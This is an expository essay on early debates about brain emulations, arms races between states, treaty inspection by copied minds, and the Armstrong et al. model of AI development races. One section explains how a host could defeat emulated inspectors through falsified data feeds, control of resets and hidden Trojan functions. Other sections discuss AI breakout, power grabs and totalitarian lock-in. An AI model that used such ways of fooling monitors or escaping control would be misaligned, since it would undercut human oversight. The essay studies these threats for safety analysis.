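Hanson had argued in 1994 that copying would drive wages down, at the limit to just enough for an emulation to rent the computer it runs on. Shulman added that even a modest advantage would then decide who survives. If the members of a superorganism do 10 per cent more work per hour of computing than everybody else, they can pay up to 10 per cent more for computers. Once they bid the rent up, an ordinary emulation's wages no longer cover it.

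Superorganisms might also find it easier to profit from research. If an improved worker copied itself as much as it could, its wages would soon fall to subsistence and nobody would recover the cost of the research. Software companies use copyright to prevent such copying, but Shulman expected the temptation to pirate emulations to be far greater, because labour makes up so much of business spending. A superorganism could limit its own copying to keep prices high. He concluded that such groups could easily dominate an unregulated market.

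Competitors in this race would have reason to skip careful testing. If an alteration raised output but brought some risk of insanity or changed values, groups that refused it might fall below subsistence, so most would adopt it. Shulman feared that this could eventually produce a population that earlier humans and emulations would have considered worthless. The argument applies to firms as well as hostile governments, but only after somebody has made the first emulation.

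### What regulation would cost a state

A government could forbid disposable copies or risky experiments within its borders. Shulman thought it might need emulated police officers to enforce the rules, perhaps members of a superorganism so that their values stayed stable. Other countries would be a bigger problem than enforcing the rules at home.

If an economy that allows these practices doubles every four weeks, a 26-week lead lets it grow to about 90 times its original size while its rival stands still. But a rival with stricter rules would probably grow too, only more slowly. If the permissive economy doubles every *a* weeks and the strict one every *b* weeks, and they start at the same size, then after *T* weeks

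permissive economy ÷ strict economy = 2^(T/a − T/b).

If the permissive state's economy doubled every four weeks and the strict state's every five, the permissive economy would be about six times as large after a year. If the rules raised the strict state's doubling time to eight weeks, the permissive economy would be about 90 times as large. The strict state could abandon its rules to keep up, or keep them while its rival's influence spread, possibly by force. Shulman concluded that competition within and between countries would tend to make superorganisms predominate unless a singleton could control the process.

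These ratios come from very fast growth. If one economy doubled every ten years and the other every twelve and a half, which is the same proportional handicap, the gap after one year would be about 1.4 per cent. Most governments would accept that gap in return for safety.

The effect of a ban also depends on which practice a government bans. Shulman described the gain from disposable workers as something like a one-off multiplier. If it tripled output, it would be worth a little more than six weeks of growth in an economy that doubles every four weeks, though it could be worth more if the state used the extra output to build computers faster. Experiments that keep improving the workers would widen the gap year after year. A state might therefore manage without disposable workers but find it very hard to restrict experiments, which pose most of the danger of changed values.

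### A first strike that costs nine lives in ten

In the paper's short military example, Shulman imagined two powers, one populated by superorganisms and the other by individuals who mainly care about themselves. Either could destroy the other completely by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants.

The self-concerned power has a strong reason not to strike, since each of its inhabitants would face a 90 per cent chance of death. The superorganisms would see the same losses as "no worse than the normal deletion and replacement of everyday affairs". They could restore the dead from saved states as they built new computers, partly with what they had captured. An attacker reduced to a tenth of its former size would need about 3.3 doublings to recover, which would take about 13 weeks at four weeks per doubling.

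Nuclear deterrence works because governments expect to lose more from retaliation than they could gain by attacking. A superorganism has no better defence against retaliation than anyone else, but it minds the deaths much less. It could still deter its neighbours, but their threats would have much less effect on it.

The example generously assumes that retaliation would leave a tenth of the population alive, with enough factories and power stations to rebuild. A superorganism might not mind losing most of its members, but opponents could instead threaten to destroy all its saved states or its capacity to make computers, which would stop it from pursuing its aims. A third power that stayed out of the war and kept doubling every four weeks would also be ten times larger by the time the attacker had regained its old size.

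Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, made the claim more cautiously. They wrote that some superorganisms, depending on their motives, may have a military advantage because they do not care about individual casualties, as long as the group can recover and better achieve its aims. They also wrote that if members of a group do not fear punishment for themselves, criminal sanctions may have to target the group's goals or whoever created it.

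They also gave a reason for attack that was not in the 2010 paper. Killing a human population destroys a country's output, but an attacker who hacks into a digital society could delete or replace its inhabitants and keep the computers for its own use. This incentive would not be limited to superorganisms. But they thought rivals might be more likely to race to grow until one had overwhelming military dominance than to launch a costly attack at once.

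### Inspectors copied from both sides

The same tolerance of deletion could help enforce a treaty. Shulman imagined two states, each with a government staffed by copies of its own superorganism. They want to restrict a dangerous technology but don't trust each other, so they form monitoring teams that include copies from both governments and send them into both countries.

Because each government would have a representative on the team whose loyalties it had tested, neither would have to believe the other's inspectors. Every member would also have an independent way to alert the outside world, so no member could hide a violation by outvoting or silencing a colleague.

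Since the inspectors are software, the country that hosts them might try to alter them. Shulman proposed running them inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering and whose code both governments could read beforehand. The inspectors would also jointly check incoming camera images and other data, to make it harder for the host to deceive only some of them.

The team's outgoing messages would be short and public, to stop an inspector from sending home military secrets in code. A team that could report only "compliant" or "violation" once a day would send at most 365 bits a year, far too few for a weapon design. That would be enough for a secret encryption key, which is often 256 bits long, but an inspector who leaked one this way would have to raise false alarms in public.

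Finally, the teams would regularly return to their saved states. Unlike human inspectors, they would then forget what they had seen, so a government could let them look at almost anything without fearing that a rival would use the information to attack it, except as punishment for breaking the treaty. Returning to saved states would also stop the inspectors' loyalties from drifting.

Shulman wrote that the teams would observe and test every member of the world's population for violations, and that the system could be extended to many superorganisms until it amounted to a singleton.

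### Where the inspection scheme could fail

Open-source code lets both sides know what program they agreed to run, but it does not prove that a particular computer is running it. The host controls the building, the electricity and perhaps the processors. If it supplied altered chips, it might be able to read or change the inspectors while everything appeared normal. The parties would have to make the hardware together, or each would have to trust a factory that the other could not influence.

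The inspectors would also be easy to isolate. A human inspector can walk round a building and knock on a wall, whereas an emulation knows only what comes in through its data feeds. If the host controlled all the cameras, the same false footage could fool both members of a team. Jointly built cameras and robots would help, but they would also need guarding.

Control of the resets is another problem. A host that could reset a team before the team reported could erase the evidence of its own violation. A government that could delay its representative's reset could use that representative as a spy. The parties might require a published report and both sides' approval before any reset, but then either side could preserve the inspectors' memories by refusing. Even if nobody abused the resets, a programme spread over many months might look innocent on each visit, and inspectors who remembered nothing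 would not see the pattern. Any notes they kept might contain the secrets that the resets were supposed to protect.

Each side would also let copies of its trusted officials run on its rival's territory. Bostrom and Shulman noted in 2023 that an attacker with exact copies of a digital mind could experiment on them to find a psychological weakness, perfect an attack and then use it on everyone copied from the same original. Under the 2010 scheme, a rival that stole one inspector might therefore be able to manipulate a whole government. Using inspectors copied from a different original would limit the damage, but they would need testing too, and the government might trust them less.

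The scheme also comes too late to prevent a race to build the first emulation, because it assumes two states that have already succeeded and whose governments consist of superorganisms. A state without emulations would have nobody to contribute to the team. At best, joint inspection could help control later competition between states that have them, including experiments on the emulations' minds.

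### What Bostrom and Shulman kept in 2023

*Propositions*, by Bostrom and Shulman, is a set of tentative claims that they were not ready to endorse officially. It includes an idea from the 2010 paper, which they cite along with Hanson's later book on emulations. A digital mind with full access to a private computer would report whether it had found criminal activity, then discard its memories of the inspection. Its source code might be open so that everyone could verify how it works. Bostrom and Shulman add that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

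The discussion of treaty enforcement changes more. It replaces teams copied from the people who govern each state with "treaty bots", AI systems engineered to enforce an agreement. For many purposes, these would need at least human-level ability. Two rivals might build one together and make it transparent enough for both to understand, but the more skilled side could hide a "Trojan horse", a function the other side cannot detect. The less skilled side could instead design the bot and let its rival inspect it, but this works only if the less skilled side can build a good enough bot.

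Mixed teams avoid only part of this problem. Each government supplies its own inspector, but somebody still has to write the program that the team runs in. Bostrom and Shulman were also less sure that AI could help states reach an agreement than that it could help enforce one. That is a significant limit for arms control, where governments may refuse to sign because they expect to win.

### Treaty, constitution or permanent tyranny

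Shulman wrote that a government could make billions of copies from saved states to staff its army, bureaucracy and police, with perhaps one such copy for every other resident. These copies could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction or limits on the copying of emulations, and they could protect a liberal democratic constitution. They could also keep a totalitarian government in power permanently, which he counted as an existential risk, meaning a threat to destroy humanity's future or drastically reduce its potential.

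The new element is that a dictator's rule could become permanent. Past dictators needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse orders or join a coup. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how automation could remove this dependence. It is less conclusive about ageing. The economist Bryan Caplan thought that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggested that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. If Sandberg is right, a ruler's immortality matters less than an army's permanent loyalty.

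A constitution enforced by copies could still allow some changes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could be stable against every kind of change except those it endorses, such as changes made by democratic vote. Much would depend on who chose the saved state and who could replace it, since a police force made of one person's copies might defend either the right to vote or one family's rule for centuries.

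Bostrom and Shulman observed that a government might build enforcement bots for its own use by relying on developers it trusts, which rival powers building a treaty bot together cannot do. This suggests that the more dangerous bots, those loyal to one government, could arrive before neutral treaty bots. The two recommended that nobody build autonomous military or security forces without joint control by several groups in society and active measures against coups. They also warned that peace might become harder to keep if governments could reliably prevent their people from revolting against a war.

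In 2010 Shulman weighed two dangers that Bostrom had described: a takeover by emulations with objectionable values, and unrestrained competition that gradually eliminated human values such as happiness and humour. He thought superorganisms would increase the first danger and reduce the second. He advised choosing, testing and bringing up the first emulations carefully, so that any later superorganisms would keep more of humanity's values. A race to produce the first emulation would leave less time for this work.

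### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in October 2011, in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He objected mainly to the idea that sharing values would be easy. In nature and in human organisations, he argued, winners often enforce loyalty in small groups but achieve much less of it in large ones; a team, for example, shares more than a nation does. Values may also be hard to separate from the rest of a mind, so they may change as parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances. Finding and correcting every divergence could be hard.

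He thought that short-lived copies of a single mind would reduce innovation. Copies assigned to different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learn into one mind. The emulation that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Evolution and culture have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so selecting for extreme loyalty might weaken other traits, such as mental agility.

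Hanson thought property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains more easily. An emulation could agree before its creation to start life with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay. It would have to accept the deal peacefully, but it would not need to be devoted to a superorganism. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to protect them from theft or enslavement by copies of other people, and extending those rights to dealings among one person's copies would take little extra effort.

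In his 2016 book *The Age of Em* (an "em" is an emulation), Hanson expected most emulations to be temporary copies, deleted after a short task and often made along with their whole team, so deletion itself was not the main disagreement. In 2011 he also accepted that workers copied from one highly trained emulation would coordinate somewhat better, but he saw no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation.

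His case is strongest on markets, where courts can enforce the contracts. It is weaker on war and treaties, because no court can compel rival states to keep their word. Hanson quoted the 90 per cent example and agreed that coordination can bring huge gains in war, but questioned how far it requires shared values. He did not discuss the joint inspection teams.

Still, his point about scale weakens the military example more than he said. If a country contained thousands of competing groups of copies, each would care which groups were in the surviving tenth, and the country would not treat its losses as routine. But a single lineage in command of the weapons might order the attack anyway. Deterrence therefore depends on who controls the government and the armed forces, even if superorganisms never make up most of the population.

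### Trade, theft and the order of arrival

In an online discussion of the paper, another critic thought its picture of competition belonged to the Cold War. He argued that advanced societies would be much more likely to trade with each other, and that trade was unlikely to threaten humanity's survival. Shulman replied by pointing to Hanson's own work on space colonisation. Shulman had used it in the paper to describe colonists who compete by putting nearly everything they have into expanding faster, which leaves little for lives worth living even if no one fights.

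Trade between digital societies might also be less secure than trade between human ones. A country that wants another's engineers today has to hire them or buy what they make. If the engineers were files, it could steal copies and put them to work. Bostrom and Shulman pointed out that most of a state's wealth might consist of the intellectual property embodied in its digital minds, so a single act of piracy could destroy the value of that property. Trade would still be profitable wherever such theft was difficult, so computer security would be important to keeping the peace.

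The same critic doubted that emulations would matter economically, because other intelligent machines would already be doing most of the intellectual work. Shulman largely agreed, saying that emulation probably would not come first. He said the paper explored what would follow if it did, and that some of its arguments applied to other kinds of AI. He described a danger that depended on emulation coming first, but did not predict that states would race to develop it.

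*AGI and Lock-in* also expects newly designed AI before emulations, and applies resets, testing and supervision mainly to that AI. Its authors note that some of these methods would raise severe ethical problems if used on human minds, and that AI systems might matter morally too. Designers might be able to build a new AI with no concern for its own survival, whereas an emulation would usually start with a human fear of death. The first emulations might therefore be easier to deter than such an AI, though none of these authors put it this way. That advantage would last only until competition or deliberate selection favoured emulations who no longer minded dying.

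## 2009–2012: Whether a lead in emulation would buy time for safety

Early emulations might keep their human motives for only a few calendar years, but if they ran fast enough, they could do a lot of research in that time. Salamon and Shulman thought the first project to produce emulations might use those years to work out how to build safe AI before anyone else built dangerous AI.

She presented their argument in August 2011 at AGI-11, a conference on artificial general intelligence at Google's headquarters in California. Of all the early work, their argument is the most direct answer to whether a race to emulation would be safer than a race to de novo AI. They gave a hesitant yes for emulation itself.

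### An unstable stage

Salamon counted four possible futures as lasting ones: human extinction, totalitarianism, a controlled intelligence explosion, and an uncontrolled one. She considered both business as usual and a world with emulations temporary, so she asked whether going through a period with emulations would make a good lasting future more or less likely.

A world with emulations would not last because emulations could do AI research. If human researchers are clever enough to design AGI, copies of them running faster would design it sooner, unless somebody stopped such research for good. The emulations themselves might also change. Salamon compared the brain to spaghetti code, a program so tangled that it is hard to improve one part at a time. But evolution improved brains by trying variations, and developers could do the same. A clan of copies of one person might also take over,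 by economic means or by hacking, and then invent a powerful AI.

She still thought the odds were probably better with emulation, mainly because emulations are "a relatively known quantity". They would have human values, though she acknowledged with a picture of marching soldiers that this has drawbacks too.

### Preparing before the technology arrives

Developers in a race have much less reason to skip a precaution if somebody has already done the work. Salamon thought people could do more of the safety work in advance for emulation than for de novo AI, since emulations would be more or less like humans. With de novo AI, researchers may not know what to guard against until they have a design.

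Her conference abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (2011), mentions two kinds of preparation. A project could use psychology to choose whom to scan. It could also use mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people pursuing their own interests do what an institution needs. For example, a project could test whether rewarding its ordinary staff for reporting colleagues' mistakes leads to honest reports, years before anyone was emulated.

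In the talk Salamon went further and showed a drawing of the Panopticon, a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching them. A project could use Shulman's method of testing copies from a saved state to build an organisation out of people whose behaviour in narrow roles it already knew. The organisation might then be more predictable than any individual in it. Salamon called this dystopian and said that moral objections might rule it out. Even without such an organisation, she thought emulations might be more careful than other people. They could live indefinitely, so they might take a longer view, and having lived through one technological upheaval, they might take the next more seriously.

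Only some precautions can be taken in advance. Testing whether a particular copy is sane, or whether the emulation software slightly distorts a person's judgement, requires a working emulation, and a government in a hurry might cut those tests short. But even a hurried project could use a well-chosen candidate and rules that others had already tried out.

### Four thousand years

Salamon took her example from the nuclear race, in which the United States was four years ahead of the next country. Suppose the leader in a similar race reaches emulation first and has enough computers to run emulations a hundred or a thousand times faster than people. Then

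subjective time gained = lead time × speed.

If emulations ran at a thousand times human speed, a four-year lead would give them 4,000 subjective years "in which to design more careful safety measures", or 400 years at a hundred times human speed. Shorter leads could still be useful, since a team of emulations that needed fifty subjective years of thought would finish in about 18 days at the higher speed and six months at the lower one.

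In the same year, Shulman and Armstrong used this kind of multiplication to explain why a short lead in AI might tempt a state to race. Salamon argued that a leader so far ahead would no longer need to hurry.

Fast emulations could also supervise AI. If a human overseer takes an hour off, an AI running a thousand times faster than a person has the equivalent of nearly six weeks to itself. An emulated overseer running at the AI's speed could take a subjective hour off and leave the AI alone for only that long, and further copies could cover the gap. Salamon's abstract listed such supervision among the main benefits, and Armstrong similarly wrote in an online discussion that an emulation able to keep pace with an AI would make it harder for the AI to break out. He also thought emulation would make it far easier to give an AI acceptable goals. For instance, its designers could tell it to do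 whatever a particular emulation would advise after a thousand subjective years.

Another benefit is that computers would seem slow to fast emulations. A researcher running a thousand times faster than normal does a thousand years of thinking in a calendar year, but her computer does only one year of calculating, so she has a thousandth as much computing power for each year of thought. Salamon expected this to encourage researchers to understand their designs instead of relying on brute force. She quoted Yudkowsky's joke about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", which says that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. If emulations sped up as computers did, she said, this law would no longer hold for them.

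Computing power would still grow every year for biological researchers elsewhere. The emulations could also get around the limit on their own computing power. A project with enough computers to run a thousand fast emulated researchers could pause half of them and use the freed machines for brute-force experiments.

### What the leader would need

The calculation holds only if there is plenty of hardware. At the 2008 roadmap's lower estimate, one emulation running at a thousand times human speed would need 10^21 calculations per second, or about a million of today's high-end AI chips. At the higher estimate, it would need ten billion. If hardware were scarce when the first emulation ran, it might run no faster than a person, and four years would give it only four years' worth of thinking.

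Ample hardware is also dangerous. A participant in an earlier online discussion pointed out that anyone with a computer powerful enough to run an upload would find it much easier to develop AGI by trial and error. Rivals could therefore develop AGI without careful theory, using the same computers that would give the leader thousands of years to work out that theory.

The lead also has to last, and the four years between the American and Soviet atomic bombs may be a poor guide to how long it would. Both countries built the same technology, but a rival to an emulation project could be dangerous without producing an emulation. If the rival is four years from emulation but only one year from a dangerous AI, a thousandfold speedup gives the leader 1,000 subjective years rather than 4,000. Theft of the emulation file could end the lead even sooner.

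Finally, the leader has to spend the time on safety. A government that had paid for the project would probably want emulated engineers, weapons designers and doctors too. A fuller version of the calculation, which is not Salamon's, is

subjective years of safety work per researcher = speed × calendar years until a rival has emulations or dangerous AI × share of working time spent on safety.

Emulations running at a thousand times human speed would get 4,000 years of safety work out of a secure four-year lead if they spent all of it on safety. If they ran at a hundred times human speed, had one year before a rival caught up, and spent a twentieth of their time on safety, they would get five years. Ordinary researchers could get five years by starting earlier.

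Nobody knows whether a person could work for centuries and keep the same values. Another participant in that earlier discussion objected that humans are not stable goal systems over long periods. Resets like those Shulman had proposed would keep the researchers' motives stable, but every new copy would have to learn the field again from its predecessors' notes. If each copy worked for twenty subjective years before a fresh one took over, 4,000 years would take 200 generations.

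### The same lead as a chance to seize power

Four months after the conference, Hanson (2011), in *Hurry Or Delay Ems?*, considered whether to speed up emulation. He thought civilisation would be especially vulnerable to collapse or a "central power grab" during the transition. The transition would be least disruptive if computing power were the last technology to mature, and most disruptive if the last were cell modelling, the ability to describe mathematically how each neuron behaves.

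Salamon's calculation works best in the scenario Hanson feared most, where powerful computers are already plentiful when somebody completes the final piece of neuroscience. Only then could the first emulations run a thousand times faster than people. If computing power comes last, the first emulations will be slow, and a small lead will give the leader little extra time for safety and little opportunity to take over. Whether a large lead is reassuring depends on whether the leader can be trusted, and winning a race is not evidence of that.

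Hanson most favoured speeding up cell modelling, favoured speeding up scanning somewhat less, and weakly favoured delaying computing. He argued that emulations would make civilisation richer and so help it survive most disasters, and that emulations would survive biological disasters especially well. He gave less weight to the fear that a single machine would suddenly take over the world, which he thought unlikely. But he thought that if nobody could prove in advance that an AI was safe, people would control it better by being numerous and fast compared with it, which was another reason to hurry emulation.

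He later added an opposing consideration from his readers. Some people hope the world will soon organise itself to regulate competition, so they want as little upheaval as possible before then. They would prefer to delay emulation because it would bring faster change.

### If dangerous research speeds up too

In an online discussion in 2012, one participant accepted that whoever dominated emulation could spend thousands of subjective years on the theory of safe AI. Without emulation, he thought, researchers probably had only 50 to 80 years. But he pointed out that people working on dangerous AI could use emulations too. If ten people are building AI carelessly for every one working on safety, and all of them start to think a thousand times faster, the ratio is still ten to one. Safe AI and catastrophe would both come sooner by the calendar. Careful researchers would gain only if they got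 emulations before everyone else, and he saw no reason to think this was more likely than solving the problem of safe AI beforehand.

Another participant replied that the race for emulation would be fairer. Safe AI is much harder to build than AI without regard to safety, so in a direct race careful researchers need far more resources than careless ones. If safe AI takes five times as much work, they need five times the resources to finish at the same time. In a race for emulation both sides have the same task, so a small advantage in resources might be enough to win. The first participant agreed that this improved the odds but still thought them low, because careful researchers were unlikely to get more resources than all the other AI projects combined.

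The second participant also argued that the winner need not be a safety group. Anybody who dominated emulation would already have most of what AI could offer, and would have no strong reason to build it immediately. They could take subjective years to think, and might decide that safe AI was the best way forward. The sceptic replied that they would have no strong reason to rush "but natural stupidity". He concluded that researchers should develop enough theory beforehand to make a deliberate delay respectable.

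The point about the winner's motives is the better reply, since it requires only that the leader is secure and reasonably sensible. Security is the weaker of these two assumptions. A leader one calendar month ahead of its nearest rival has a lead of 83 subjective years at a thousand times human speed, so it has little reason to panic. But once the rival has emulations running just as fast, the two are racing again, and biological diplomats would be far too slow to negotiate a truce between them.

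### Neuromorphic AI on the way

Even if emulation is the safer route, people might not be able to make it come first. Salamon said she was most uncertain about this part. Of the technologies that emulation needs, she thought computing would be hard to speed up. Engineers had already had some success automating brain imaging. Computational neuroscience, the study of how neurons process information, looked like the most likely bottleneck, and more research funding might speed it up. But progress in all three would also speed up brain-like AI, and she did not know whether emulation or brain-like AI would gain more.

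The Singularity Institute held a workshop on these questions later in 2011, and according to its report, neuromorphic AI was likely to arrive before emulation. One reader did not see why. He agreed that researchers would be able to simulate neurons before a whole brain, but said this did not make it easy to turn neurons into a mind. Another replied that evolution had already optimised neurons for intelligence, and that the brain is a working example of how to connect them. Some parts of the brain are also simpler than others, so researchers would probably be able to simulate those first.

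Armstrong reported that people who knew more about neurobiology generally thought it would be harder to get neuromorphic AI from partial emulation. This is a reason to doubt the workshop's forecast, especially since a critic noticed that none of the participants seemed to be an academic neuroscientist.

*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reported a poll of participants at a January 2011 conference at the Future of Humanity Institute. Of the 32 people who answered a question about what the first human-level machine intelligence would be like, 8 expected something close to an emulation, 12 a brain-inspired design and 12 something fully artificial. The sample was small, and only about 41 per cent of participants returned the survey. But three quarters of those who answered the question did not expect emulation to come first, so anyone who wanted it to would probably have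 to change the course of research considerably.

A race would make this harder. A laboratory that wants to copy a particular person has a reason to continue until the copy is complete, but a government that wants cheap intelligence might stop as soon as a simulated piece of brain could learn something useful, because the remaining work would preserve a person's memories and character without necessarily adding much power. This is an inference, since the talk did not discuss what racing governments would accept. But one participant in the online discussions found no account on a large brain-simulation project's website of how it would scan an individual's brain, while the project's promised benefits included "brain-enabled robots".

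The order in which technologies mature also matters. An earlier commenter imagined researchers emulating the one-gram brain of a small mammal at a thousandth of its natural speed, which would take roughly a million times less computing power than emulating a human brain in real time. The demonstration might persuade a military to spend billions. If programmers could then make the software much more efficient, human emulations might follow within years, before AI researchers could learn much from them. If not, everybody would have to wait for computers to become a million times more powerful. The commenter thought this would take two decades, which assumes that computing power doubles every year. If it doubled every two years, the wait would be four decades.

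During that wait, AI developers could use everything neuroscientists had learned about the brain. So the order Hanson preferred, with computing power last, would reduce the danger of a sudden power grab but leave the most time for neuromorphic AI to appear first. If neuroscience came last, developers would have less time to use its findings, but the first emulations could be fast enough to give their owner an enormous advantage.

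Neuromorphic AI might also be less safe than either emulation or AI designed from scratch, according to an argument of Bostrom's that Eth (2017) recounts in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*. It would be messier than AI designed from scratch, and so harder to give the right values, and unlike an emulation, it would not have the character of a known person. A push for emulation that ended in neuromorphic AI could therefore leave the world worse off than no push at all.

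Salamon mentioned another possible order, in which people first build a limited AGI they can partly control and use it to develop emulation. The emulations would then work on more sophisticated AGI. Nobody would have to speed up neuroscience beforehand, but people would have to control the first AGI without help from emulations.

### From hoping for emulation to advising against a push

Opinion among these researchers seemed to change over two years. The Singularity Summit regularly drew more than 800 scientists, entrepreneurs and other thinkers, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Singularity Summit* page. The conference met in New York in 2009 and 2011, and smaller workshops followed both meetings. Salamon reported in her abstract that in an informal poll at the first workshop, the "vast majority" thought emulation would allow a safer entrance to AGI.

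Someone who was there recalled that almost everybody hoped for uploads before AGI, including Yudkowsky, Hanson and everyone from the Singularity Institute. The only exceptions were people building AGI without working on its safety. According to another account, the hope came mainly from fear that AI would improve itself very suddenly, rather than from any particular optimism about emulation, so it is weak evidence that emulation would be safe. Still, Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed on the preferred order even though their views of AI were among the most different.

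Participants in the two-day 2011 workshop estimated the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14 per cent if de novo AI came first, whether or not its designers had tried to make it safe. They nevertheless advised against accelerating the technologies needed for emulation. The deciding reason was that faster progress towards emulation would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner, and they thought that having less time to prepare would lower the chance of success. According to the report, the advice was the group's best guess so far, and the method of collecting opinions had many shortcomings.

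The two workshops seem to conflict partly because participants were answering different questions. In 2009 they said which technology they would rather see first, and in 2011 they considered whether anyone should try to make it arrive first. Someone can hope that emulation arrives first and still refuse to fund it, if the money might help a more dangerous competing technology or start the race earlier.

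An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 30 per cent if emulation comes first, 7 per cent if neuromorphic AI does and, as before, 14 per cent if de novo AI does. A research programme makes emulation and neuromorphic AI each 10 percentage points more likely to come first, and de novo AI less likely by the same total. The shift towards emulation adds 1.6 points to the overall chance of a good outcome (0.10 × 16), and the shift towards neuromorphic AI subtracts 0.7 (0.10 × 7). The net gain is 0.9 points, so the programme does more harm than good if the earlier arrival of superintelligence lowers that chance by more than 0.9 points. If the programme made neuromorphic AI 25 points more likely instead of 10, it would do more harm than good even without any effect on timing.

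A push for emulation would also leave governments fewer years to negotiate a treaty, although the workshop's advice did not depend on this. By Salamon's calculation, the loss might be trivial, because an emulated researcher running a hundred times faster than a person could do five years of thinking in 18 days. But emulations could not make up the time if they never arrived, or if they belonged to a government with no interest in the problem. They could also speed up research on safe AI much more easily than they could help states trust each other.

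Armstrong estimated that researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, by contrast, had a weak consensus in favour of emulation, though he stressed that his colleagues' views differed. The correspondent who had asked him concluded that with one institute weakly for emulation and the other weakly against, there was no strong case for pushing either way.

### Choosing what to speed up

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, set out a more general policy with Salamon in their 2012 chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. Bostrom had proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Muehlhauser and Salamon extended this idea to scientific and philosophical work and called the result differential intellectual progress. They wanted work on making AI safe to advance faster than work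 on making it capable, so that the first superhuman AI would be safe, since there might be no second chance.

A reader asked whether the workshop's argument about timing was also a reason not to accelerate de novo AI. Muehlhauser said it was, and that the chapter explicitly recommended against doing so. The institute therefore wanted people to avoid hurrying either technology until they knew more about safety, and was not advising anyone to choose de novo AI over emulation.

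Unlike arms control, paying for safety research and not for faster AI does not require rivals to agree. A single foundation can do it, and no inspections are needed. But the two kinds of research are hard to tell apart. The same reader had mostly stopped working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, because it seemed to help dangerous AI as much as safe AI. He guessed that emulation research might offer more opportunities to make progress without contributing much to neuromorphic AI, and asked whether anyone was looking for them.

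A government in a race has less incentive to put safety first, as Shulman and Armstrong had argued. Private funders who followed Muehlhauser and Salamon's advice could add to the world's knowledge of safety, but they could not make a government wait for it. They also could not easily hold back AI long enough for emulation to come first. The same difficulty remains in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, where most of the benefit depends on a global moratorium on AI.

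## 2013: A mathematical model of a race between development teams

In October 2013 Armstrong and colleagues modelled the argument about racing and safety mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, how much safety a team gives up to finish first depends on its lead, its dislike of its rivals and what the teams know about each other. Most later formal work on AI races refers to the paper.

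### The rules of the race

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

score = c − s,

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. From then on only the winner's precautions matter. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

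Because a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, a team with a lead of 0.2 in capability can choose a safety level 0.2 higher than its rival's and still tie. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score, so if µ is 10, most capability gaps between two teams are too large to close this way. If µ is 0.1, the winner depends almost entirely on which team takes more risk.

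A team values its own working AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's working AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team does not care who wins, while at 1 it considers a rival's working AI as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's working AI.

They then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Real teams might reach it gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts.

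### Two teams that can see each other

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team has two options. It can hold back, which is worth (1 − e) × s to it, because the leader's AI works with probability *s*. Or it can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Its own AI then works with that probability, so overtaking is worth almost s − Δ. It holds back if

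(1 − e) × s ≥ s − Δ,

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ ÷ e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses

s = Δ ÷ e, or 1 if Δ ÷ e is more than 1.

Under the paper's formula, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 give the leader a safety level of 0.4 and a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.25, safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent, although neither team has become better at building AI. Doubling the lead instead would have the same effect. If the teams are exactly level and there is any enmity between them, the winner takes no precautions and disaster is certain.

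The derivation has a small gap. In the first example, the leader could also stay at a safety level of 0.3 if its rival chose 0.1, since it would lose the race by being any more cautious. The rival would rather lose than win at 0.1, but the rules allow this choice. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, closed the gap by adding luck to the model. A team that might win by luck has a reason to avoid safety levels at which it would rather lose. They found a single equilibrium, which approaches Δ ÷ e as the role of luck shrinks to zero.

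### How knowledge changes the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know less. In one case, no team knows even its own capability. They thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work.

All the teams then choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ µ, and winning is worth e × s more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. In return it accepts ε more risk in the 1 ÷ n of cases where it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when

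s = µ ÷ (e × n), or 1 if that is more than 1.

In the other case each team knows its own capability *x* but nobody else's. Strong teams can expect to win without taking many risks, so safety rises with capability:

s = x ÷ (1 + e × (n − 1)), again with a maximum of 1.

Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might hand out gives the overall risk. For two teams, the formulas in the paper produce these chances of disaster:

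| Enmity | Maximum capability µ | Nothing known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

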